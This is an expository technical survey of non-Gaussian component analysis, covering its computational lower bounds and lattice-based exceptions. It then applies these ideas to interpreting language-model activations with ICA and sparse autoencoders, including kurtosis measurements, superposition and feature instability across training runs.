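To turn this into a limit on algorithms, we consider those in the statistical-query model, which have no access to individual observations. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) defines the model this way: the algorithm submits a function f with values between −1 and 1 and receives the expectation of f(x) with an error of at most τ, called the tolerance. An ordinary algorithm can answer such a query by averaging f over about 1/τ² observations. The model covers spectral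 methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search, including the approaches of most methods described earlier.

The theorem of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart applies when A has a finite χ²-divergence and p is large compared with m. It also assumes that clearly different hidden directions produce clearly different distributions. For any constant c between 0 and ½, a statistical-query algorithm that learns the distribution accurately then needs at least 2^Ω(p^(c/2)) queries, unless it uses a tolerance below roughly

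p^(−(m+1)(1/4 − c/2)) √χ²(A),

where Ω hides a constant factor and χ²(A) is the divergence of A from a Gaussian. The number of queries is exponential in a power of the dimension. The argument uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The distributions that hide A along these directions are almost uncorrelated with each other, so one answer of limited accuracy can rule out only a few of them.

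If we ignore χ²(A), averaging to the required tolerance takes about p^((m+1)(1/2 − c)) observations. Since c can be small, this threshold is close to p^((m+1)/2). The table gives the threshold for the blurred k-point distributions, omitting constants.

| Hidden distribution | Matched moments m | p = 100 | p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow peaks | 3 | 10 thousand | 1 million |
| Three narrow peaks | 5 | 1 million | 1 billion |
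| Four narrow peaks | 7 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

Exhaustive search would need a number of observations proportional to only 100 or 1,000. With many more than p^((m+1)/2) observations, a simple spectral algorithm applied to the array of (m+1)th moments finds the direction in polynomial time. The gap in the table is therefore about as large as it can be for this model.

Translating tolerances into sample sizes is only a heuristic. The model allows answers to be wrong in the most unhelpful way within the tolerance, whereas sampling errors are random. It also excludes algorithms that use the exact values of single observations, which matters in some cases.

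Many ordinary sources match only the first few moments of a Gaussian. A Laplace or uniform source first differs in the fourth moment, so m is three and the threshold is about p² observations. A skewed source, such as a centred exponential, differs in the third moment, which lowers the threshold to p^1.5. A particular algorithm can need more observations than the threshold, as FastICA did when it failed with p² observations in the experiments mentioned earlier.

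### Guarantees for polynomial-time methods

Several algorithms provably find non-Gaussian directions in polynomial time when the signal differs from a Gaussian at some fixed, low moment order r. The power of p in these guarantees grows with r, so they are compatible with the lower bounds.

*Structure from Local Optima* (Vempala and Xiao, 2011) studies the rth moment of w·x as a function of the unit vector w. It shows that each local optimum lies entirely in either the non-Gaussian subspace or the Gaussian one, unless the moments up to order r are all Gaussian. An algorithm can therefore collect local optima, which are much easier to find than the global maximum. It climbs along the gradient and uses second derivatives to escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads upwards.

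The theorem requires every direction in the signal subspace to depart from Gaussian behaviour by at least a certain amount. Either a moment of the projection differs from its Gaussian value, or a mixed moment of the projection with perpendicular directions shows that they are dependent. The earlier pair Z and εZ meets this requirement at order four. The projection onto Z is exactly Gaussian, but the mean of Z²(εZ)² is 3, whereas it would be 1 if Z and εZ were independent.

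The Reweighted PCA algorithm of Tan and Vershynin uses a different fact, which they prove in *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*. If x and x′ are independent draws from the same distribution, and |x| and x·x′ have the same distributions as they would for standard Gaussian vectors, then x is standard Gaussian. The matrix described earlier uses the lengths, and the algorithm's second matrix weights pairs of observations by their inner product. The algorithm is guaranteed to find at least one non-Gaussian direction if the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that the tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's up to scale. The required sample size is a polynomial whose degree grows linearly with r.

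Recovering the whole subspace is harder because errors accumulate. Each estimated direction is slightly wrong, so removing it leaves data that no longer fit the model exactly. Goyal and Shetty report in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* that the running time of Vempala and Xiao's algorithm is doubly exponential in the number of non-Gaussian dimensions. Repeating Reweighted PCA takes time exponential in that number, but Tan and Vershynin conjecture that polynomial time is enough.

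Goyal and Shetty avoid the problem by looking for the Gaussian directions first. A Gaussian has the largest entropy among variables with a given variance, so their algorithm searches for a projection with maximal entropy, removes that direction and repeats the search in the remaining dimensions. The dimensions left at the end form the estimate of the non-Gaussian subspace. The theorem assumes that the signal is sub-Gaussian and that each of its one-dimensional projections differs clearly from a Gaussian in one of the first r moments. This excludes the pair Z and εZ, which Vempala and Xiao's condition allows. For fixed r, the running time is polynomial in p and in the inverse of the permitted error, even if the signal has many dimensions.

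### Lower bounds for wider classes of algorithms

A bound for statistical queries might only reflect a weakness of that model, so later work has looked at stronger models. Sum-of-squares algorithms replace a hard search over v with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program treats products, up to some degree, of the entries of v as separate unknowns. It requires averages of low-degree polynomials in v·x over the sample to be close to their values under A. If the program has no solution, the data contain no hidden direction of this type. Raising the degree makes the program more powerful but slower to solve.

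Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues applied this method to purely Gaussian data, where a good algorithm should rule out a hidden direction. They proved that the program usually fails to rule one out with fewer than p^((1−ε)(m+1)/2) observations. This holds for any fixed ε above zero and for degrees up to nearly √(log p), if A satisfies mild moment conditions. The threshold is essentially the same as for statistical queries.

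Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, considered polynomial threshold tests, which compute any polynomial of all the observations and decide by its sign. Earlier bounds covered only polynomials whose mean differs between the two cases by much more than their standard deviation, but a polynomial's sign can help distinguish the two cases even when the difference is smaller.

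For even m and any constant c between 0 and ¼, they proved that a polynomial threshold test cannot work reliably with fewer than p^((1/4−c)m) observations unless its degree is at least a small power of p, which would make it extremely slow to compute. This exponent is about half the earlier one, and it cannot be raised much in general. They show that for fixed m and certain specially chosen distributions A, a test with degree proportional to log p succeeds with only about p^(m/4) observations. The two older models predict that no efficient test of this kind exists. The exponent (m+1)/2 in the table therefore does not always hold, although the required sample still grows as a power of p that increases with m.

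### Gaussian pancakes and lattice problems

None of these bounds rules out a cleverer kind of algorithm. For one type of hidden distribution, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm works, but it depends on the cryptographic assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving random linear equations modulo a whole number q when each right-hand side contains a small error. School algebra would solve the equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe the errors make the problem so hard that they base encryption on it.

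*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) replaces the whole numbers with Gaussian vectors. Each observation x comes with the fractional part of γ(v·x) plus a small Gaussian error of size β, and the task is to find v. If we keep only the observations whose fractional part is zero, v·x must lie close to a multiple of 1/γ. The data then form thin parallel layers, called "Gaussian pancakes", about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. With γ = 10 and β = 0.01, the layers are 0.1 apart and 0.001 thick, so a histogram of v·x would show narrow, evenly spaced peaks.

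The comb's low-order moments are almost the same as a Gaussian's, even when the layers are far apart. For example, a variable that takes integer values k with probabilities proportional to exp(−k²/2) has variance 0.9999998, although the gaps between its values are as wide as the Gaussian's standard deviation. In general, the variance of such a comb differs from 1 by about 8π²γ² exp(−2π²γ²), which is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ at γ = 10. Because this difference is so small, a simple algorithm from Bruna and colleagues that finds v by estimating a covariance matrix takes time exponential in γ².

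They also proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for hard lattice problems, if γ is at least 2√p in their scaling and γ/β is bounded by a polynomial in p. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and a typical problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector. An algorithm that finds v in random data would therefore give approximate solutions even in the worst case, for the hardest lattices.

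Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, connected the two versions of LWE directly, without quantum computation. Their result also covers layers that are much further apart. If ordinary LWE takes nearly exponential time, continuous LWE is already hard when γ is slightly larger than √(log p). Under the same assumption, it follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the density of every mixture of slightly more than log p Gaussians in p dimensions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) finds that the resulting lower bound nearly matches the running time of a polynomial-regression method, with an exponent of about γ² in both.

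This evidence applies only when A is essentially a mixture of narrow Gaussians. For other moment-matching distributions, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues note that no such reduction is known and that LWE may be the wrong starting point.

Practical lattice cryptography often uses structured lattices, whose algebraic symmetry makes computations faster. The reductions above start from ordinary LWE and from general lattices, which lack this symmetry. An algorithm that worked only for structured lattices would therefore not weaken the evidence that Gaussian pancakes are hard to detect.

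### When a lattice algorithm finds the direction

If A is discrete and the data contain no noise, polynomial-time lattice algorithms can also recover the hidden direction v from a number of observations proportional to p, however many moments match. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) is one of the papers behind this result.

A hidden random sign shows how this is possible. Any p + 1 vectors in p dimensions are linearly dependent, so from p + 1 observations we can compute numbers λ₁, …, λ_{p+1}, not all zero, with

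λ₁x₁ + ⋯ + λ_{p+1}x_{p+1} = 0.

Taking the inner product with v gives

λ₁ε₁ + ⋯ + λ_{p+1}ε_{p+1} = 0,

where each ε_i = v·x_i is +1 or −1. We know the λ_i, so we are looking for small whole numbers that make this sum vanish. The LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices, can do this in polynomial time if we know the λ_i to enough digits. Once we have the signs, the equations v·x_i = ε_i determine v, up to an overall sign.

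The method uses the exact values of individual observations, which a statistical-query algorithm cannot access. It doesn't contradict the theorem for statistical-query algorithms, because a discrete distribution has an infinite χ²-divergence from a Gaussian. The method also tolerates very little noise. If v·x_i is 1.001 instead of 1, the sum is no longer zero and there is no exact relation to find. Measured data nearly always contain more noise than that, so the exception matters mainly for interpreting the theory, because it shows that a problem that is hard for several broad classes of algorithms may still be easy for an algorithm outside them.

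### False directions in Gaussian data

The opposite error, already mentioned for ICA, is to find a non-Gaussian direction where none exists. Its severity depends on the number of dimensions and observations.

Kurtosis is affected first. Along the direction of a single observation, w = x₁/|x₁|, that observation has a projection of |x₁|, about √p, while the others have projections of size about one. The one large value adds about p²/N to the average fourth power. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 observations, whitened with the sample covariance, the excess kurtosis along w is about 9, three times that of a Laplace source. It is still about 0.9 with 10,000 observations and falls to about 0.01 with a million. For kurtosis, the number of observations N therefore has to be much larger than p², not just much larger than p.

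The same calculation for the moment of order m + 1 gives p^((m+1)/2)/N. An algorithm that maximises this moment therefore needs about as many samples as the spectral method to distinguish a hidden direction from such accidents.

A direction that depends on one extreme observation is easy to expose by deleting that observation, but false clusters are harder to dismiss. Suppose we label each observation +1 or −1 at random, independently of the data. After the data are whitened with the sample covariance, each direction gives a vector of N projected values, and these vectors span a random p-dimensional subspace of N-dimensional space. The vector in this subspace closest to the labels has a correlation of about √γ with them, where γ now stands for p/N. Its entries therefore look like draws from a mixture of two Gaussians centred at ±√γ, each with standard deviation √(1 − γ), and their excess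 kurtosis is about −2γ².

| Dimensions per observation, p/N | Centres of the two groups | Standard deviation within a group | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.10 | 0.99 | −0.0002 |
| 0.1 | ±0.32 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | ±0.71 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | ±0.95 | 0.32 | −1.62 |

When p/N is above one half, the histogram has two separate peaks even though the labels are meaningless. As p approaches N, the data can reproduce any labelling almost perfectly. A search that chooses labels to fit the data can produce visible structure at lower ratios.

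Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out the limits for Gaussian data with a known identity covariance. If p/N tends to zero, the histograms of all projections become Gaussian. If the ratio tends to a positive constant, some projections remain non-Gaussian, and the ratio determines which shapes are possible. If it tends to infinity, then for any chosen distribution, some projection comes arbitrarily close to it. These results hold whatever measure of non-Gaussianity the search uses, so replacing kurtosis with a more robust statistic cannot eliminate these spurious projections when p and N are comparable. Restricting the search to directions that involve only a few coordinates does eliminate them, but a real signal may not lie along such a direction.

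We can check a direction w by projecting new observations onto it. If we choose w from one half of a Gaussian sample, the projection of the other half onto w is exactly Gaussian, because w does not depend on those observations. The extreme value and the false clusters disappear. The projection onto a real non-Gaussian direction keeps its shape in the second half, provided the first half was large enough to locate that direction.

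## Why most directions in a language model's activations look nearly Gaussian

A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and projecting them onto a random direction usually gives a histogram that resembles a bell curve. A sum of many non-Gaussian sources looks much the same, and ICA can often separate those sources. The bell curve therefore doesn't show that most of the activation space is Gaussian, with directions that no method can identify.

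### Measurements on three models

In June 2026, Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured the excess kurtosis of projections in three small open language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer they recorded one million activations of the residual stream, the vector that successive layers read and add to. Each activation belonged to one randomly sampled token (a word or piece of a word) in a public text collection. They divided every activation by its length, a step called row normalisation, and projected the results onto three kinds of direction:

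- 32,768 random directions per layer
- the dictionary entries, or decoder directions, of publicly available SAEs
- the read-out directions that FastICA found in the same layer.

In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions were clearly less so, and the ICA directions were the least Gaussian. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mainly confirms that the search worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't optimize for non-Gaussianity.

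The gap between the SAE and ICA directions is harder to interpret. Liu and Han used the SAE's decoder directions as read-out directions, although decoder directions resemble mixing columns. Unless the data are white, reading out along a mixing column generally mixes in other sources and makes the result look more Gaussian. The SAE features may therefore be less Gaussian than these read-outs.

Liu and Han also examined 150 ICA components by hand, 50 from each model, drawn at random from those that had converged. An annotator looked at the tokens with the highest scores, proposed a label, and tested it on sentences that should or should not activate the component. For example, one component in the first layer of GPT-2 scored −22.4 on the word "after" in a sentence about homework, but replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The annotators gave 127 components a high-confidence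 label. A second annotator then tested those labels on new sentences, which supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6.

| Model | Median excess kurtosis | Range | High-confidence labels (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23.5 | −1.1 to 298 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 0.2 to 234 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 22 | 0.5 to 268 | 40 |

The components closest to Gaussian were the hardest to label. Ten of the 150 had an excess kurtosis below 2, and only one of these received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. Six of the ten had values between 0.2 and 0.5. By a rough estimate, the same search in purely Gaussian data of this size would also return values of a few tenths, so these six may be due to chance. Projecting new documents onto them would show whether their non-Gaussianity is real. The audit did not include random directions, so we don't know how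 many of those the annotators would have labeled.

An older result is consistent with this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a weak correlation between the kurtosis of a feature's activations and an automated interpretability score (0.24 in the text, 0.15 in a table). Their SAE sets negative feature values to zero, which by itself raises the kurtosis. A zero-mean Gaussian variable treated this way has an excess kurtosis of 2.4.

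### Components that did not converge

FastICA normally stops when no component changes by more than a small threshold between iterations. With one million activations, 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers met this criterion. Two more met a weaker one, which requires only 95 per cent of the components to be stable, so up to 38 of a layer's 768 components can still be changing. If a layer failed both criteria, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer components than dimensions.

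Several Gaussian sources could produce such an unstable tail, because rotating them into each other barely changes the function that FastICA maximises. But non-Gaussian components can also converge slowly or oscillate. The audit excluded the unstable components, so its success rate doesn't apply to them.

Fitting FastICA with fewer components than dimensions doesn't show how many sources are Gaussian either. Standard implementations first apply principal component analysis, which can discard non-Gaussian sources with little variance, as happened in simulations by Risk and colleagues.

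Liu and Han have since released new fits with the full number of components in every layer. The ICA Lens release for Gemma has 2,304 components in each of 26 layers, fitted with 50 iterations per layer. The one for GPT-2 has 768 in each of 12 layers, fitted with 20 iterations on about 5.5 million tokens. The iteration count is the same across layers in each model, which suggests that the fits stopped after a fixed number of steps, so a full set of components doesn't mean that all of them converged.

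### The Diaconis–Freedman theorem

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian if almost all the data vectors have nearly the same length and almost all pairs of them are nearly perpendicular (see Meckes, 2008, *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*). The data need not contain any Gaussian source. For example, the corners of a high-dimensional cube centred at the origin meet both conditions, although each coordinate takes only two values.

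If a data vector in d dimensions has length σ√d, its projection onto a random direction is approximately Gaussian with variance σ², because one coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is approximately Gaussian. If all the data vectors have this length, their projections all have approximately this distribution, so the histogram of projections, averaged over all directions, is nearly Gaussian.

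The second condition ensures that most directions resemble this average. Two perpendicular vectors have almost independent projections onto a random direction, so chance deviations largely cancel across the data. Meckes proved a version for a fixed number of dimensions and data vectors. For any one smooth, bounded test function, the typical deviation from the Gaussian value is of order 1/√d if no direction has too much variance.

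The conditions are essentially necessary as well as sufficient, according to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011). If the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses a related result to explain why a Gaussian often fits data well in one to three dimensions but very rarely in many dimensions.

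This theorem describes the distribution across tokens along one direction, which is also what matters for ICA. Two similar-sounding findings concern individual vectors, so they don't show whether a direction is Gaussian across tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the projections of one fixed vector onto many random directions are approximately Gaussian, which is true of any vector. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured the excess kurtosis of the coordinates within single vectors. It was about −0.1 for the residual vectors after the first block of a trained network, and between 29 and 79 for hidden variables inside that block.

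### How much kurtosis is left

If the sources are independent, we can calculate how far a projection is from Gaussian. Take whitened coordinates aligned with the sources, a unit vector w, and sources with excess kurtosis κ_i. Because cumulants add, the projection has excess kurtosis

Σ w_i⁴ κ_i.

The squares of the weights add up to one, so their fourth powers are small unless a few sources dominate. The average of w_i⁴ over random directions is 3/(d(d + 2)), by a formula that Meckes uses. If all d sources have the same excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtosis along a random direction therefore averages 3κ/(d + 2).

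Suppose GPT-2's 768 dimensions contained 768 independent sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 100. A feature that is either on or off, and on for a share q of tokens, has excess kurtosis 1/(q(1 − q)) − 6, so a value of 100 means the feature is on for just under 1 per cent of tokens. A random direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 300/770 = 0.39, and most directions would be within a few hundredths of that. On a plot, the distribution along such a direction would be hard to tell from a Gaussian. But the standard error of excess kurtosis for N independent Gaussian samples is √(24/N), or 0.005 for one million samples, so 0.39 would be about 80 standard errors from zero.

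Tokens are not independent, because neighbouring words share a topic and a style. If we cautiously count each of the collection's 10,000 documents as one observation, the standard error rises to 0.05, and 0.39 is still about eight standard errors from zero. Resampling whole documents would measure the uncertainty better.

The formula does not directly predict the values Liu and Han found, because they did not draw their random directions in whitened space. Without whitening, sources with long mixing columns contribute more to a typical projection. If a single source with an excess kurtosis of 100 supplied half the variance of a projection, it would add 25 to the projection's excess kurtosis.

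For whitened data with any kind of dependence between the sources, the average excess kurtosis over random directions is

3(E|x|⁴/(d(d + 2)) − 1).

This depends only on the lengths of the whitened activations. A random baseline near zero therefore shows that these lengths vary little, but not whether the sources are Gaussian.

### More features than dimensions

Many interpretability researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian, but that a superposition of many of them looks increasingly Gaussian because of the central limit theorem.

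If m independent features have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ, and their mixing columns are spread evenly over d whitened dimensions, then the average excess kurtosis of a random direction is about 3κ/m. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and κ = 100, this average is 0.018, which is less than four standard errors from zero when estimated from a million independent tokens.

Individual features are also hard to see in this model. When activations are projected onto a feature's own column, that feature supplies only d/m, or 4.7 per cent, of the variance, and the projection has an excess kurtosis of about 0.24. The median GPT-2 component in the audit had an excess kurtosis of 23.5, roughly a hundred times higher. The model could match that only if its features were about a hundred times rarer or differed greatly in strength.

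If the mixing columns of the independent non-Gaussian features span the whole space, no direction is exactly Gaussian, even if the activations also contain Gaussian sources. This follows from the earlier argument using Cramér's theorem.

The central limit theorem applies to such sums only under certain conditions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, relies on Lindeberg's version, which requires that no single term dominate the variance, and calls the connection to language models speculative. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference from other features behaves like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but a model can arrange correlated features so that they reinforce one another. A sum of features arranged this way need not be close to Gaussian, however many there are.

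### Three explanations for a Gaussian-looking direction

A direction's read-out can have a nearly Gaussian histogram for three reasons. It may contain only Gaussian sources. It may be a sum of many non-Gaussian features, none of which dominates. Or it may contain one non-Gaussian feature too weak to show up against Gaussian noise.

A weak feature can barely change a projection's kurtosis and still be easy to find with labelled data. Suppose the on/off feature from the earlier example, with an excess kurtosis of 100, supplies 1 per cent of a projection's variance and Gaussian noise supplies the rest. The projection then has an excess kurtosis of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, which is only two standard errors from zero with a million independent tokens. But the projection's mean is about one standard deviation higher when the feature is on. If we could label the roughly 9,500 tokens where it is on, this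 difference would be about 100 standard errors from zero. Because this comparison needs labels, we can only use it for a property we already have in mind.

The table shows how the results of three measurements would differ, assuming independent sources.

| Measurement | Only Gaussian sources | Many non-Gaussian features | One weak feature in Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis with more and more tokens | Tends to zero | Usually settles at a small non-zero value | Settles at a very small non-zero value |
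| ICA components that make up the projection, tested on new documents | All nearly Gaussian | Many clearly non-Gaussian | At most one clearly non-Gaussian |
| Mean projection on tokens with and without a labelled property | No difference | Small differences for many properties | A difference for one property |

None of these measurements is conclusive by itself. Positive and negative excess kurtosis can cancel in a sum, so the skewness and the sixth cumulant are worth checking too. ICA finds at most as many components as there are dimensions, so in superposition each component may be a mixture of features. The labelled comparison can miss a feature because nobody thought of the right property.

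Meckes suggests another test, which is to look for projections that are closer to Gaussian than the Diaconis–Freedman effect would explain. In the example with 768 sources, random directions have an excess kurtosis of about 0.39. A value of 0.00 in a large sample would be unlikely for a typical sum of these sources, and would suggest that the direction depends only on Gaussian sources. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) instead describes the interesting projections as those that are far from Gaussian. That rule is sensible for finding structure, but it would miss the directions that could show whether any Gaussian sources exist.

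The random directions in the three language models most likely look nearly Gaussian because each is a sum of many features. Of the 150 audited components, 140 had an excess kurtosis above 2, and a random direction generally combines many components. This doesn't rule out additional Gaussian sources, especially among the components that failed to converge.

### Activation norms and outlier tokens

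A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which can make every direction look non-Gaussian. Suppose the activations are Gaussian except that one token in a thousand has a vector ten times as long, pointing in a random direction. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of about 24, as high as the median GPT-2 component in the audit, although no direction is special.

Row normalisation removes this effect and helps FastICA converge. With one million activations, only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers met the strict criterion before normalisation, compared with 8 after it. Under the weaker criterion, the numbers were 6 and 10.

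Row normalisation also makes the random directions used as a baseline look more Gaussian. If every vector has length one, the average fourth moment over random directions is fixed. If the activations also have zero mean and similar variance in all directions, this fourth moment corresponds to an excess kurtosis of −0.008 in 768 dimensions, whatever the activations represent. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so their excess kurtosis can differ.

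Normalised data also no longer follow the linear model exactly. If X = AS, dividing by the length of X turns each source S_j into S_j/|X|. When one source is unusually large, it makes the vector longer and all the other rescaled sources smaller. The rescaled sources are therefore dependent even if the original ones were independent, and the theorems about mixing columns apply only approximately. The error is small if the lengths hardly vary, but then there is less need to normalise. ICA Lens' *Future projects* lists the effect of normalisation on the geometry of activations as an open question.

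Normalisation does not remove outliers that differ in direction. Suppose the first token of every document had nearly the same activation. These tokens make up about 0.2 per cent of the collection, so the direction that separates them from the rest could have an excess kurtosis of around 500. It would be a real non-Gaussian direction, but it would only mark a position in the document. The newer Gemma fit leaves out the special token that marks the start of each text. For other outliers, we can repeat the analysis without the most extreme tokens and check which components remain.

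### Why kurtosis favours features of single tokens

Liu and Han also measured how much context each component needs. For each of the component's strongest examples, they found the shortest passage ending at the example's token for which the component was still among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. They called the average length of these passages the effective receptive field. The longest passage they tried had 11 tokens.

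Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models.

| Component | Average tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "data" | 1 | 234 |
| The word "have" | 1 | 163 |
| Cryptography and computer security | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Accusations of bad behaviour | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Immigration policy | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Citation markers | 7.5 | 94 |

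Keeping only components with an excess kurtosis above 10 would retain the two single-word components and discard the ones for cryptography, accusations and immigration policy. The citation component is an exception to this tendency.

Frequency probably explains part of the pattern, since a specific word is rare, while a topic can affect many tokens in a document. By the earlier formula, an on/off feature that is on for 0.1 per cent of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 995. This falls to 95 at 1 per cent, 5 at 10 per cent and zero at 21 per cent, although the feature still has a skewness of 1.41 at that point.

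Common ways of judging interpretability may add to this bias. Liu and Han point out that when a component responds to a single word, its top examples show the cause directly, which makes it easier to label. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAE features that respond to few different tokens received higher interpretability scores. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked SAE features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. The correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores may therefore partly reflect how easy single-token features are to describe. To search for features that depend on context, we should compare components with similar frequencies and examine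 those with moderate kurtosis.

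## Whether unstable learned features reflect Gaussian indeterminacy

If a network's activations had an exactly Gaussian part, the mixing columns for that part could rotate without changing the distribution of the activations. Dictionaries from separate training runs should then agree on that part's subspace but disagree on the directions inside it. Researchers have found a pattern like this in SAEs, but a Gaussian part is only one of several possible causes.

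Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder direction (the weights that compute the feature's strength) and its decoder direction both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two runs of a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent, and even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one.

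Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training loss, which has many local optima. They compared single directions, so their result supports the part of the prediction about directions but doesn't test the part about subspaces.

### Stable and unstable features in 96 dictionaries

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again changing only the initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used TopK, which keeps the largest feature values (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. For every feature of one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (at most 5 per cent).

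The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words. The term "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of these descriptions, compared with 11 per cent of those for stable features.

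The decoder directions of the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available, against about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable features. The leading directions of the unstable set in one run also approximated the unstable set in another run well.

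This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because a random subspace with about 450 of the 768 dimensions would already contain 59 per cent of the squared length of an average vector. A second result is harder to attribute to chance, because a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from the decoder directions of one run worked almost as well on another run. The unstable features therefore seem to occupy a reproducible region, as the prediction requires.

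Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared and unstable ones dominated. The activations of such a network are not Gaussian, even though its weights usually are, so this result does not show how SAEs behave on Gaussian noise. A random network still assigns a fixed vector to each token, so rare words produce rare vectors. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify such sparse structure.

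Heap and colleagues came closer to a Gaussian comparison with a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new Gaussian vector as input. Interpretability scores fell almost to chance, whereas random networks with ordinary inputs often scored close to trained networks. But the control makes only the inputs Gaussian, and the nonlinear layers that follow can make the activations non-Gaussian.

### Ambiguity from the data and from the training method

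An SAE can fail to find directions that the data determine. Suppose two independent sources lie in a plane, and an SAE has four features that form two opposite pairs at right angles. (It needs pairs because feature values cannot be negative.) With two features active at a time, the SAE can reconstruct every point of the plane exactly, even if all four features are rotated together by any angle. The reconstruction error is therefore the same at every angle, both for Gaussian sources, whose directions no method can find, and for Laplace sources, whose directions ICA finds easily.

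Disagreement between runs thus reflects Gaussian indeterminacy only if the distribution itself does not determine the directions. Runs can also disagree because the training method does not use information that the distribution contains.

A different training objective can remove the disagreement. Many SAEs of the older ReLU type are trained with an ℓ1 penalty on the sum of the feature values. The table gives the average of this sum for the four-feature SAE when the sources' mixing columns are perpendicular.

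| Two independent sources | Features along the mixing columns | Features rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, variances 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Uniform, variances 1 and 1 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian, variances 1 and 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Gaussian, variances 4 and 1 | 2.39 | 2.52 |

The penalty is smaller at the true directions for Laplace sources but at the wrong ones for uniform sources, where runs could agree with each other and all be mistaken. For Gaussian sources with equal variances, the penalty doesn't determine the angle. With unequal variances, it selects the principal axes of the covariance, whatever the true columns are. Neither agreement nor disagreement between runs therefore proves whether the distribution determines the directions.

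Gerasimov and colleagues supported their explanation with a synthetic experiment. They built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 lying in one plane, and summed eight directions to make each artificial activation. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. The features matched to the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they occupied was similar across runs.

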